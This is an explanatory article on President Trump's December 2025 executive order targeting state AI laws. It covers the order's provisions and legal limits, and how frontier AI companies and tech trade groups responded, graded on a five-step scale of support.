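# How frontier AI companies responded to the December 2025 executive order against state AI laws

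## What the December 2025 executive order does

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, and the Federal Register published it five days later as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order directs the Justice Department to sue states over AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. It directs other agencies to look for federal money they can withhold from those states, and it asks two White House advisers to draft a bill for Congress to pass that would override such laws nationwide.

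OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, the frontier developers that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are among the companies with the most to gain or lose from the order. Major AI developers were already calling for a single national standard before Trump signed it, but this did not amount to approval of the order, which contains no such standard. The order directs agencies to start working against state laws immediately and leaves the national standard mostly to Congress.

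### Why a president cannot repeal a state law

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which binds state judges to follow federal law even when their own state's laws conflict with it. *Federal Preemption* (2023), a Congressional Research Service primer for members of Congress, describes two ways this happens. A federal statute or regulation may state outright that it overrides state law, or a court may infer that it does. A court may infer this if federal rules cover a field so completely that states cannot add their own, as with nuclear safety, if a company cannot obey both laws, or if the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. In all these cases, judges look for the purpose of Congress. They sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to displace the states' ordinary powers over health and safety, though the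 Supreme Court has applied that presumption inconsistently.

A president can use an executive order to announce a policy and direct executive branch officials, but generally not to cancel a state statute (Bullock, 2025, *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*). A federal agency can sometimes preempt state law with a regulation, but as a rule only where Congress has given it the power to do so. Bullock, who writes for the legal research group LawAI, concludes that the December 2025 order does not preempt any state law or purport to.

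The order did not block states from enacting or enforcing AI laws, although Arroyo (2025) described it as doing so in the opening line of *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*, before summarising it section by section. New York's governor signed a frontier AI law eight days after the order, and California's took effect three weeks after it. In *President Trump’s Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws*, the law firm Gibson Dunn advised businesses to plan to keep complying with the state laws that applied to them.

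### Three state laws at issue

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, issue transparency reports and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services (California Legislature, *Artificial intelligence models*, 2025). It also protects employees who report safety violations. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties for breaches (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

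New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes similar requirements. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and she signed those changes on 27 March 2026. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes it as aligned with SB 53.

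The Colorado AI Act of 2024 would mainly have required developers of "high-risk" AI systems, and the businesses that used them, to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination (Colorado General Assembly, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The businesses would also have had to complete impact assessments, tell people when such a system played a substantial part in a consequential decision about them, and offer an appeal. The act never took effect, because Governor Jared Polis signed a lighter replacement on 14 May 2026, weeks before the start date of 30 June (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), keeps duties of notice, correction and human review, which begin in January 2027.

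The Colorado AI Act is the only state law that the order singles out. That act regulated the use of AI in decisions about individuals, regardless of who built the system, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act regulate the development of frontier models.

### Two defeats in Congress

Trump issued the executive order after Congress had twice declined to override state AI laws. Republicans first tried to do so in their 2025 budget bill, with a moratorium that would have banned states from enforcing such laws for ten years. They tied it to the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment Program (BEAD), a federal grant programme of about $42 billion, so that states would have to choose between broadband money and their AI laws. Members of both parties opposed the moratorium. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* counts 17 Republican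 governors and 40 state attorneys general among the objectors.

Two Republican senators, Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, agreed on a version of the moratorium that would have lasted five years and exempted certain state laws. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the deal collapsed during the Senate's overnight votes. This is why some accounts call the measure a five-year pause and others a ten-year one. Early on 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the tax bill, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) called the measure the top priority of major technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta. Their support was for an act of Congress and came five months before the executive order.

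The second attempt came in November, when Trump urged Congress to attach a federal standard to the annual defence bill or pass it separately. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, led the effort. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Again Drops Bid to Block State AI Laws* reports that major AI developers supported a federal standard during this attempt. On 19 November, while the defence bill was still being negotiated, a draft executive order leaked. Axios' *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws* (2025) noted that an order would be far weaker than legislation. A White House spokesperson dismissed talk of possible orders as speculation, according to Hendrix's *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws* (2025).

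On 2 December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, told reporters that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). On 8 December Trump announced on social media that he would sign a "ONE RULE" order that week, saying that no company could be expected to get 50 approvals every time it wanted to do something. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Says He’ll Sign Executive Order Curbing State AI Rules* (2025) reported that Republican governors, including Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, had condemned the push to override state laws.

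At the signing, Trump repeated the complaint about 50 approvals. That complaint doesn't describe these three laws well, since none of them makes a developer wait for a state to approve a model. New York's comes closest because it requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with a state office, keep it current and pay a share of the office's costs.

### What sections 3 to 8 tell agencies to do

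The order's stated policy is American dominance in AI through a "minimally burdensome national policy framework". Section 3 gave the Attorney General 30 days, until 10 January 2026, to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose sole job is to challenge state AI laws that are inconsistent with that policy. A court can't strike down a law just because it is inconsistent with a president's policy, so each suit needs a separate legal ground. The order suggests that a law may unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations may preempt it, or that the Attorney General may judge it unlawful in some other way.

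The commerce argument relies on the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine under which courts strike down state laws that interfere too much with trade between states. Bullock thinks the argument is unlikely to succeed against the best-known AI laws. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court held that such challenges generally fail unless the state has purposely discriminated against out-of-state businesses, and even people who favour the argument tend to admit that the AI laws do not do this. The weakness of the argument from existing federal regulations is that there were few federal AI regulations for a state law to conflict with.

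Section 4 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish an evaluation of state AI laws that identifies "onerous" ones. The order defines "onerous" only as conflicting with its policy. At a minimum, the Secretary must identify laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs, and laws that may compel companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. The truthful-outputs test matches the order's complaint about Colorado. The disclosure test could cover SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which are disclosure laws. The list supplies candidates for lawsuits, determines which states lose broadband money and starts the time limit in section 6.

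Section 5 required the Commerce Department to issue a notice, by the same date in March, making states with listed laws ineligible for "non-deployment" BEAD funds, the broadband money that states had planned to spend on something other than building networks. Bullock cites an estimate of more than $21 billion for these funds. The order exposes any state whose law the department lists, whereas the failed moratorium, in its final drafts, would have put at risk only states that accepted part of an extra $500 million.

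It is unclear whether the department can lawfully cut off BEAD money. Congress set a formula for distributing the money and did not authorise the department to withhold it for unrelated reasons, but the BEAD statute makes the department's decisions unusually hard to overturn in court. The order requires the cut-off only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

Section 5 also requires every federal agency to assess whether it can limit its discretionary grants, not just broadband funding, to states that either have no conflicting AI law or sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant runs. This review has no deadline. Bullock considers section 5 the part of the order most able to affect state legislation, since the prospect of losing money for years could deter a legislature even if the state would win in court. The threat would affect some states more than others. Daniel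 Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, whom Bullock quotes, argued during the moratorium debate that small conservative states with large rural populations need the BEAD money, while California and New York can do without it.

Once the Commerce Department publishes its list, section 6 gives the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission 90 days to open a proceeding on whether the commission should set nationwide rules on what AI developers must report and disclose about their models. Such rules would override any state laws that conflicted with them. This is the closest the order comes to a national rule for frontier developers that an agency might make without a new act of Congress. The obstacle is the commission's authority, because it regulates telecommunications services and AI is not one. Bullock reports that specialists almost universally deny that the Communications Act lets the commission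 regulate AI.

Section 7 gave the Federal Trade Commission until 11 March to issue a policy statement based on the argument that state laws forcing companies to alter a model's truthful output require them to deceive. The federal ban on deceptive business practices would therefore override those laws. Bullock could find no earlier case in which the commission had used the ban to preempt a state civil rights or consumer protection law. A policy statement generally cannot preempt state law on its own, though companies and the Justice Department could cite it in court. The argument also fit Colorado's act poorly, because the act covered only "unlawful" differential treatment and did not appear to require any model to produce a false answer.

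Section 8, which has no deadline, requires Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, to prepare a legislative recommendation to Congress for a uniform federal framework that preempts state AI laws in conflict with the order's policy. The recommendation may not propose overriding otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, computing and data-centre infrastructure (apart from generally applicable permitting reforms), a state government's own purchase and use of AI, or "other topics as shall be determined".

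These exceptions limit only the recommended bill. The Task Force may still sue over a child safety law, and agencies may still withhold grants because of one. *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that Sacks said at the signing that the administration would not push back on such laws, but his assurance about how officials will use their discretion is not binding.

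### From the November draft to the signed text

The post *Rumored Trump EO* reproduces the leaked draft. Its text is a ChatGPT transcription of the original PDF, so small differences of wording deserve little weight. The larger ones are these:

| | Draft, 19 November | Signed text, 11 December |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy | Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence |
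| State laws criticised | California's SB 53 and the Colorado AI Act | The Colorado AI Act |
| Who secures a national standard (section 1) | The administration | The administration, acting with Congress |
| Laws the Task Force is to challenge | State AI laws | State AI laws inconsistent with the order's policy |
| Review of discretionary grants | By each agency, immediately | By each agency, in consultation with Sacks |
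| Exceptions to the recommended bill | None | Child safety, data centres, state procurement and use |

Bullock judges the draft and final versions of the order virtually identical in substance and reads most of the changes as signals. The change that matters most to frontier developers is the removal of the references to California. The draft called SB 53 burdensome, based on the claim that catastrophic risk from AI was purely speculative, and blamed state laws on a strategy of "regulatory capture". The final version dropped all of this. Bullock estimates that the deletion changed SB 53 from a virtually certain target to a probable one.

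The new language about Congress also let a company quote the order's call for a national standard approvingly without mentioning the lawsuits or the grant conditions. That would have been harder with the draft.

### Grading a company's reaction

That possibility makes it necessary to grade reactions by what a company actually said, and about what. Five grades cover the range:

- Praise for the order itself: the company, in its own name, welcomes the signing or the measures that the order sets in motion.
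- Support for a national standard only: the company says it wants one federal rule, and takes no position on the order.
- Support voiced by a trade group: an association that lobbies for its members welcomes the order, and the company adds nothing of its own.
- No comment: the company declines to speak, leaves a reporter's question unanswered or publishes nothing.
- Opposition: the company objects to the order or to its method, even if it shares the goal of a federal rule.

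Anything a company said before 19 November was about legislation or preemption in general. It cannot be a reaction to the order, because nobody outside the government had seen it yet. A trade group's statement is evidence of the group's position but not necessarily each member's, since members disagree and some belong for reasons unrelated to AI law.

The second grade is the hardest to apply because the terms are ambiguous. Bullock points out that advocates of preemption now say "federal framework" when they mean removing state laws, because the public likes the idea of a federal framework far better. A company that asks for one may want binding national safety rules or fewer rules of any kind, and neither means that it endorses suing states in the meantime.

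Press summaries often skip these distinctions. In a report on the signing, Hendrix wrote that tech firms and industry-backed groups "indicated support" for the order, without naming any firm. That may well be true of some companies, but it doesn't show where any particular company falls on the scale.

Silence needs the most care to interpret. "Did not respond to a request for comment" means that a reporter asked a question and had no answer by publication. A company that did not respond on the evening of 11 December may have been delighted with the order but seen no advantage in being quoted. It may have disliked the order but not wanted a public quarrel with the White House, or its lawyers may still have been reading it. An explicit refusal to comment shows that someone decided not to speak, but not why. Moving a silent company into any other grade requires separate evidence, such as a later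 statement in its own name.

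## OpenAI and Google: support for one national rule

OpenAI and Google argued for national AI rules for much of 2025, and both said far more about that goal than about the order. On 8 December, Insurance Journal's *Trump to Issue Order Creating National AI Rule* (2025) listed them, along with Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, as companies that had called for national standards instead of a 50-state patchwork. Trump signed the order three days later, so the list shows only the companies' general position on federal policy. There is little evidence on whether they also approved of suing states and withholding grants.

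### The case for a single rule

The companies complain most often about having to follow many different laws. In OpenAI's 13 March 2025 submission to the White House, its head of global affairs, Lehane (2025), counted 781 AI bills that state legislators had proposed that year and warned that such a patchwork "risks bogging down innovation". Two months later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing that he could hardly imagine how the company would comply with 50 sets of regulations, and asked for "one federal framework that is light touch". In November Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asked how companies could "cope with those varied regulations", according to Fox Business' *Google CEO calls for national AI regulation to compete with China*.

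The figure of 781 counts proposed bills, and most bills never become laws that companies must follow. Many of the proposals also overlap. *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules* (Meyer, 2025) gave the example of Texas and California, which both had bills pending on discrimination by AI. Meyer still thought the industry was right to fear an overly complex patchwork of state laws. That fear is easy to understand for a business that uses AI to screen job applicants in 30 states. It is less convincing from a frontier developer facing California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, because the amended RAISE Act closely resembles SB 53.

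OpenAI also argues on behalf of small firms. "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot," OpenAI (2025) wrote in an August post about state regulation. This is plausible, since reading a new statute and documenting compliance takes roughly as much legal work at a company of ten people as at one of several thousand. But a state can solve the problem by exempting small developers, which is what OpenAI asked California to do. SB 53 and the RAISE Act already put their main duties on large developers, so the burden on start-ups gives little reason to override either law.

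Small firms don't all share OpenAI's view. After the signing, seven business leaders spoke anonymously to Brady for *CEOs usually favor less regulation* (2025), which reported that smaller businesses want the industry's giants kept in check. "Rules can level the playing field," one of the seven said. Other critics say OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for some regulation could instead help the leading laboratories and make it harder for smaller competitors to keep up, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

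The two companies mentioned competition with China in nearly everything they said on the subject. In the March submission, Lehane listed state AI laws among China's strategic advantages, along with its ability to marshal energy, data and talent. He reasoned that states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, so only the American companies bear the burden. He added that state laws could reduce the quality of the training data available to American developers.

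This argument also applies to a federal law, which would be easier to enforce at home than abroad. If the worry is that American companies carry burdens their Chinese rivals escape, the remedy is lighter rules, whether state or federal. A version of the argument in OpenAI's August post does favour a single rule. The company blamed "inconsistent standards" for bogging down American firms, and a uniform law would remove the inconsistency even if it were strict. OpenAI did not estimate how much the inconsistency slows companies down. One of the leaders who spoke to Brady, the head of a California company, doubted that regulation was decisive, describing the state as having "a lot of regulation and a lot of innovation".

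The argument from federal expertise is the most persuasive of the four. In an August letter to California's governor, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) said that national bodies could carry out safety tests "that a state simply cannot do", including tests that require sensitive information and national security expertise. Under the more detailed plan in the March submission, federal agencies would test models on their own secure premises, check foreign models for back doors, and give developers classified intelligence about threats such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A state agency would probably struggle to do much of this.

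Testing and disclosure are different jobs, though. Federal specialists could test a model's answers about pathogens while California collected reports of safety incidents, without conflict. So the argument makes a good case for a federal testing body, but it doesn't by itself show that state disclosure laws should be removed. The order doesn't set up a testing body, and the only new unit it creates is the AI Litigation Task Force, which consists of lawyers.

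### What OpenAI offered the White House in March 2025

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for comments on the AI Action Plan, a strategy that Trump had ordered officials to prepare. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were among those that replied, according to Just Security. OpenAI listed preemption first among its numbered proposals, ahead of export controls.

The company proposed that the Commerce Department run a voluntary partnership with AI companies, perhaps by "reimagining" the US AI Safety Institute, which was set up under President Biden. Companies that joined would help the government stay informed about the risks and capabilities of their models. In return, they would get a single point of contact in the federal government, an easier path to government contracts and protection for the information they shared. They would also get protection from liability, including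 preemption of state rules on "frontier model security". Lehane's example of such a rule was SB 1047, a California safety bill that Governor Newsom had vetoed the previous year.

Lehane described the same bargain in an interview that Insurance Journal (2025) published that day: companies would voluntarily let the institute review their models, and the government could shield them from state rules. Meyer noted that the proposed framework "would not set rules". In March 2025, then, OpenAI wanted to replace state requirements with voluntary cooperation, at least for the companies that took part, rather than with one binding federal standard. Axios (2025) wrote that the leading AI companies had gone from begging for regulation to projecting confidence about the policies they needed to grow and beat China.

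The order that Trump signed nine months later differs from this proposal in two ways that matter for judging OpenAI's reaction. It requires nothing of the companies in return for relief from state law. The only state law it singles out, the Colorado AI Act, concerned algorithmic discrimination, whereas OpenAI's specific request concerned laws on the security of frontier models. This difference in scope shouldn't be overstated, because elsewhere in the submission Lehane complained more broadly of "overly burdensome state laws" and spoke of relief from all 781 bills.

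### Footnote 5

In a footnote to the submission's passage on the Commerce Department's role, Lehane wrote, "Federal preemption over existing or prospective state laws will require an act of Congress" (p. 6, n. 5). The administration could therefore set up a voluntary partnership by itself, but it couldn't deliver the preemption meant to attract companies to it.

By December 2025 Congress had twice declined to pass such an act, and Trump turned to an executive order. OpenAI had therefore publicly supported the order's goal while saying that a president could not achieve it alone.

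On the day Trump announced that he would sign an order, National Law Review's *OpenAI's Footnote Problem* (2025) argued that OpenAI "may have already undermined the legal foundation" of the preemption effort. In the article's view, states challenging the order could cite the footnote in court as an admission that even the main beneficiary of preemption understood that preemption needed Congress.

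That probably overstates the footnote's value in court. Judges decide for themselves what the Constitution requires, and a technology company's opinion has no legal authority. The principle is not in dispute, so a state would have much better material to cite. The law firm Loeb & Loeb stated it as settled in its summary of the order, *President Trump's Executive Order on "Ensuring a National Policy Framework"* (2025), and added that the order uses other means within the president's power.

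Those measures raise a second problem with the argument. National Law Review, writing before the final text was available, expected litigation if the order claimed to invalidate or suspend state statutes, but the signed order makes no such claim. Footnote 5 has no bearing on whether the Justice Department may sue Colorado or whether the Commerce Department may withhold broadband money, so OpenAI could have endorsed both measures in December without contradicting what it wrote in March.

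The footnote is more useful as evidence of what OpenAI believed. OpenAI's own account of the law implies that Trump's order, though called a national policy framework, did not create the national standard the company wanted. On that account, the order could at most put pressure on states and Congress until Congress acted.

National Law Review also reported that OpenAI and similar companies were expected to welcome the order and argue that it "sufficiently preempts" state laws. But about a week after the signing, Lehane again named legislation as the route to national rules, which suggests otherwise.

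### The letter to Governor Newsom

Between the submission and the order, OpenAI tried an approach that required no action by Congress or the president. Lehane wrote to Newsom on 11 August 2025, about six weeks after the Senate removed the moratorium and seven weeks before Newsom signed SB 53. OpenAI published a post about the letter the next day.

Lehane asked California to treat a frontier developer as complying with the state's requirements if it had signed a parallel set of commitments, such as the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI evaluates what frontier models can do in areas that affect national security. California would keep its law, which would still bind any developer that had done neither. Lehane wrote that OpenAI would consider being the first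 company to sign up to what he called a "California Approach" if the state took up the idea.

This request is milder than preemption because the state would choose to recognise outside commitments and could stop doing so later. It is also consistent with footnote 5. If only Congress can override a state's law and Congress will not do it, a company can still ask the state to relax its own rules.

The proposal would have suited OpenAI well. The company had announced the week before that it would sign the European code, and it had already committed to working with CAISI, so it would have met both conditions immediately. The federal route looks especially lenient, because Lehane described OpenAI's work with CAISI as evaluations of national security capabilities and set no minimum terms for the "safety-oriented agreement" that would count as compliance. A developer might have exchanged a duty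 to publish its safety framework for a private testing arrangement. The European route is easier to defend, because Lehane could say that the code already contained requirements similar to many that California was considering.

The letter also seems inconsistent with the March submission. In March, Lehane had criticised state bills partly because some followed the European Union's model of AI regulation. In August, he cited a European code as a reason to spare companies from state rules. The two positions could be consistent if OpenAI objected mainly to repeating similar work and cared less about where the requirements came from. That reading fits the August letter better than the March submission, in which OpenAI had asked for a partnership without any binding requirements.

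OpenAI's post was blunter than its letter to Newsom. The company opened the post by saying that the country had to "set clear national standards" or risk a patchwork that could slow innovation without improving safety. In the letter, Lehane praised California's leadership and asked for harmonisation. In both documents, however, OpenAI asked California to create a model that other states could follow, and it did not call for federal action against a state in either.

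### What Altman and Lehane said around the signing

The main evidence that OpenAI praised the order is one sentence in a Fortune newsletter of 15 December, in which Brady wrote that "Silicon Valley types like OpenAI CEO Sam Altman" praised the move as necessary for competing with China. The same sentence names Sacks, who championed the order, and the investor Marc Andreessen.

Brady didn't quote Altman or say when or where he had spoken. A search for Altman's own words about the order found none. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025) doesn't quote him either, although it describes the order as the culmination of months of lobbying by AI companies led by OpenAI and Google. Altman may have praised the order somewhere that received little coverage. It seems at least as likely that Brady, whose subject was the seven anonymous executives, was summarising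 Altman's well-known views on state regulation. Altman had argued for one federal framework in his May testimony, and Brady's phrase about competing with China matches what OpenAI had been saying all year.

In June 2026, Altman publicly praised Trump's AI safety order, signed on 2 June, saying that it "gets the balance right" between innovation and safety (Malik, 2026, *As OpenAI Heads For IPO, Sam Altman Says Trump’s AI Safety Order*). This was separate from the December 2025 order on state AI laws. He was therefore willing to endorse a presidential order on AI by name, but his silence in December doesn't show that he disliked the earlier order, since he may have had other reasons for it.

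When Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act, eight days after Trump signed the order, Lehane told The New York Times that OpenAI still believed in "a single national safety standard" for frontier models, "established by federal legislation". In the same sentence, he called the combination of New York's and California's laws a big step in the right direction. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* quotes his statement.

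Lehane didn't mention the order, but he was speaking for OpenAI about national and state rules barely a week after the president told the Justice Department to challenge state laws. He named legislation as the way to get a national rule, restating the position in footnote 5 after the signing. His remarks make Brady's sentence harder to accept as a description of OpenAI, though Altman may have gone further in person than the company did in print.

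OpenAI kept asking for a federal rule in 2026, but the rule it described had changed. In June it published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for a national framework that would draw on the "emerging consensus" in state frontier safety laws and make CAISI the main federal institution for frontier safety. A month later, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) called this approach "reverse federalism", meaning that states settle on common safeguards while the federal government builds towards a national standard. In September Altman told Axios that he expected Congress to establish a "basic framework".

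| Date | Statement | What OpenAI wanted | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March 2025 | Submission to the White House | A voluntary federal partnership, with preemption for companies that join | Congress, for the preemption |
| 11 August 2025 | Letter to Newsom | Credit under state law for federal or European commitments | California |
| December 2025 | Lehane on the RAISE Act | A single national safety standard for frontier models | Congress |
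| June 2026 | *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* | A national framework drawing on state safety laws | Federal policymakers |

The phrase "national standard" therefore covers two different requests. In early 2025 OpenAI wanted participating companies to be exempt from state frontier rules in exchange for cooperation. By mid-2026 it wanted a federal version of rules that states had already written. A press report that OpenAI "supports a national standard" is accurate for both dates but gives little information about what the company would accept.

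### Google's statements

Google has said less publicly about the order. Pichai's remarks come from an interview with Shannon Bream on "Fox News Sunday", which TechDator (2025) dates to 30 November 2025. He said that more than 1,000 AI bills were moving through state legislatures, and asked how American companies could deal with such varied rules and still compete with countries like China. He said the country had to "get the balance right" between innovation and guardrails, and that this would be "better done at the national level".

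Pichai spoke eleven days after the draft order leaked and eleven days before Trump signed the final version. He could have known about the draft, but Fox Business reports no comment from him on it, or on lawsuits and grant conditions. Republican leaders in Congress were still trying to put preemption into the defence bill that weekend, and his remarks fit that effort at least as well as they fit an executive order. They are also fairly mild, since he accepted the need for guardrails and said only that they would be better set at the national level.

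Some coverage presented those views as a reaction to the signing. IBTimes UK's *Trump Moves to Block State AI Laws* described the White House's justification for the order, then said that Pichai "echoed the sentiment" and added that it would help technology companies expand overseas. The article does not quote or date his remarks. It also dates the signing to 14 December, three days after it took place, and says that Trump had blocked states from implementing their own AI laws, though it later explains that the order does not automatically repeal them. The article is weak evidence that Pichai said anything about the order.

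Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, called for "a unified framework for AI development" in a post on X. The phrase describes a goal but not a method, so it could express support for the executive order, for a bill in Congress, or for both. It does not establish that Google approved of the AI Litigation Task Force or of withholding broadband money.

Both men's statements match what Google told the administration in March, when it too commented on the AI Action Plan and included state laws among its themes. The concern about varied rules therefore predates the order. An analyst who spoke to TechTarget thought Google also wanted the United States to take account of how AI law was developing abroad, including the European Union's AI Act. Pichai returned to international issues in November, when he called for countries to cooperate so that they "don't weaponize these technologies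 against each other".

### Where the two companies fall on the scale

OpenAI belongs in the grade "support for a national standard only". Lehane's December statement closely fits the definition, because Lehane made it for the company after the signing and asked for a federal rule without taking a position on the order. Brady's sentence about Altman would justify the higher grade, praise for the order itself, if Altman's own words supported it, but without them it is a journalist's summary and weaker evidence than the company's own statement.

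This reaction closely matches OpenAI's earlier position on how state laws should be preempted. The company had said in March that preemption needed Congress, and it named federal legislation again in December. The reaction matches less closely the terms OpenAI had proposed. The order offered relief from state laws without the voluntary testing that OpenAI had proposed in exchange, and Lehane did not publicly object to the omission. He also did not object to the lawsuits, so his statement can't count as opposition to the order either.

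Google gets the same grade as OpenAI, but with less confidence. Pichai's interview took place before the signing, so it cannot be a reaction to the order. If it were the only evidence, the grade would be "no comment". Walker's call for a unified framework supports the higher grade, but only weakly, because it never mentions the order. The grade also fits Google's earlier position, since the company raised the problem of state laws in March and again in November. But neither executive said that only Congress could solve the problem, as OpenAI did in its footnote. Google's public statements therefore leave more room than OpenAI's for the possibility that it was content to see the president try.

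## Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI: trade-group support and company silence

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon do not appear to have commented on the order in their own names in 2025. Brief searches for statements made between 19 November, when the draft leaked, and the end of December found none, but could have missed a short post or a remark to a local newspaper. Bloomberg Law's report on the signing quoted nobody from the three companies or from xAI.

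That is too little evidence to call xAI silent. Its founder, Elon Musk, posts very often on X, and xAI's reaction will remain unknown until someone searches all of those posts for a mention of the order.

Most of the support on record for the order came from trade groups and from Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies but is not a frontier developer. Some press accounts gave a different impression, such as ITPro's *Trump's AI executive order could leave US in a 'regulatory vacuum'*, which described the order as "welcomed by a host of AI companies".

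### Earlier positions on state law

Of the four, Meta had the clearest position before the order. In April 2025 the government released the comments it had received on the AI Action Plan. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* summarised them. Meta had warned that fragmented state rules would raise compliance costs and stifle innovation. It had also asked for an executive order declaring that training AI on public data is fair use under copyright law, which is disputed, but PYMNTS lists no request from Meta for an order on state laws.

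By August, Meta, OpenAI and Google were pressing the White House and the Republican Congress to stop states from regulating AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). Meta is also one of 41 entries on the Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations*. The list doesn't specify what the organisations were supporting, but it was most likely the moratorium that the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, was promoting in 2025.

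Microsoft's position is less clear. According to PYMNTS, Microsoft used its submission to ask for a modernised electricity grid, access to publicly funded data and national training in AI skills, and to support laws against deepfake fraud. PYMNTS lists no request for preemption. Yet when the Senate removed the moratorium in July, Bloomberg Government listed Microsoft among the companies that had made it a top priority. Microsoft is not on the committee's list of supporters, so it may have wanted the moratorium without wanting to back it publicly.

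Amazon asked for energy projects, access to chips and international standards that would make AI rules compatible across borders. The last request shows a general preference for consistent regulation, but it concerned differences between countries, not whether Congress should override California's laws. PYMNTS lists no preemption request from Amazon either, and the company is also missing from the committee's list.

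These absences are only moderate evidence, because PYMNTS gave each company only a few bullet points and could easily have left out a paragraph on state law deep in Amazon's or Microsoft's filing. It was paying attention to the subject, since it recorded explicit requests for preemption from Uber and JPMorgan Chase. It did not cover xAI at all.

### How the trade groups worded their statements

The most enthusiastic response came from INCOMPAS (2025), an association of communications and AI infrastructure companies. Its chief executive, Chip Pickering, called the order "a critical step". He particularly applauded the condition on BEAD broadband money, one of the measures that put pressure on states, as an incentive for them not to let "onerous AI laws" waste the funds. NetChoice, TechNet, the US Chamber of Commerce and the Business Software Alliance did not mention the broadband money in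 their statements.

NetChoice, which represents internet companies, came closest to endorsing the lawsuits. In *President Trump Defends America From AI Red Tape Patchwork*, NetChoice's policy director, Patrick Hedger, applauded Trump for the order. The group was "particularly encouraged" by the order's focus on the First Amendment. It cited its record of defending free speech "all the way up to the Supreme Court" and offered to assist the administration. NetChoice never mentioned the Task Force, but the First Amendment is one of the order's tests for which state laws to target, so an offer of help from an experienced litigant is hard to read as neutral about litigation.

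NetChoice also overstated what the order does. It said the order "would preempt" burdensome state rules while Congress worked on a national rulebook, but the order preempts nothing by itself. NetChoice also said the order tasks the Federal Communications Commission with developing transparency rules, when the order leaves open whether the commission will adopt them.

TechNet, a network of senior technology executives, praised the order in more measured terms. Its president, Linda Moore, complained that states had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills that year. She called the order "an important step" towards clear and consistent rules and said the administration's efforts were necessary, alongside action by Congress. She also said that states "will still play a vital role", a concession absent from the INCOMPAS and NetChoice statements.

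The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's statement, *U.S. Chamber Applauds Efforts to Address Patchwork State AI Regulations* (2025), is a borderline case because it praises the president's effort without endorsing any particular measure. Jordan Crenshaw, who leads the Chamber's technology work, commended Trump "for working to address" the patchwork. He also called it essential that Congress create a federal framework to "make permanent" a consistent national policy. The phrase suggests that he saw the order as a stopgap, since a later president can revoke it.

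The Business Software Alliance (BSA), which represents makers of business software, gave more limited support, welcoming only the parts of the order that concern national legislation. The headline of BSA (2025) welcomed the order's "Call to Advance Federal Legislation". Craig Albright, BSA's head of US government relations, said the best way to remove barriers to AI was "legislation grounded in areas of consensus". He didn't say whether the administration should sue states or withhold money from them. A month later, BSA (2026) observed that state lawmakers were moving forward regardless of the order, and proposed "Preempt With Precision" as a guiding principle for Congress.

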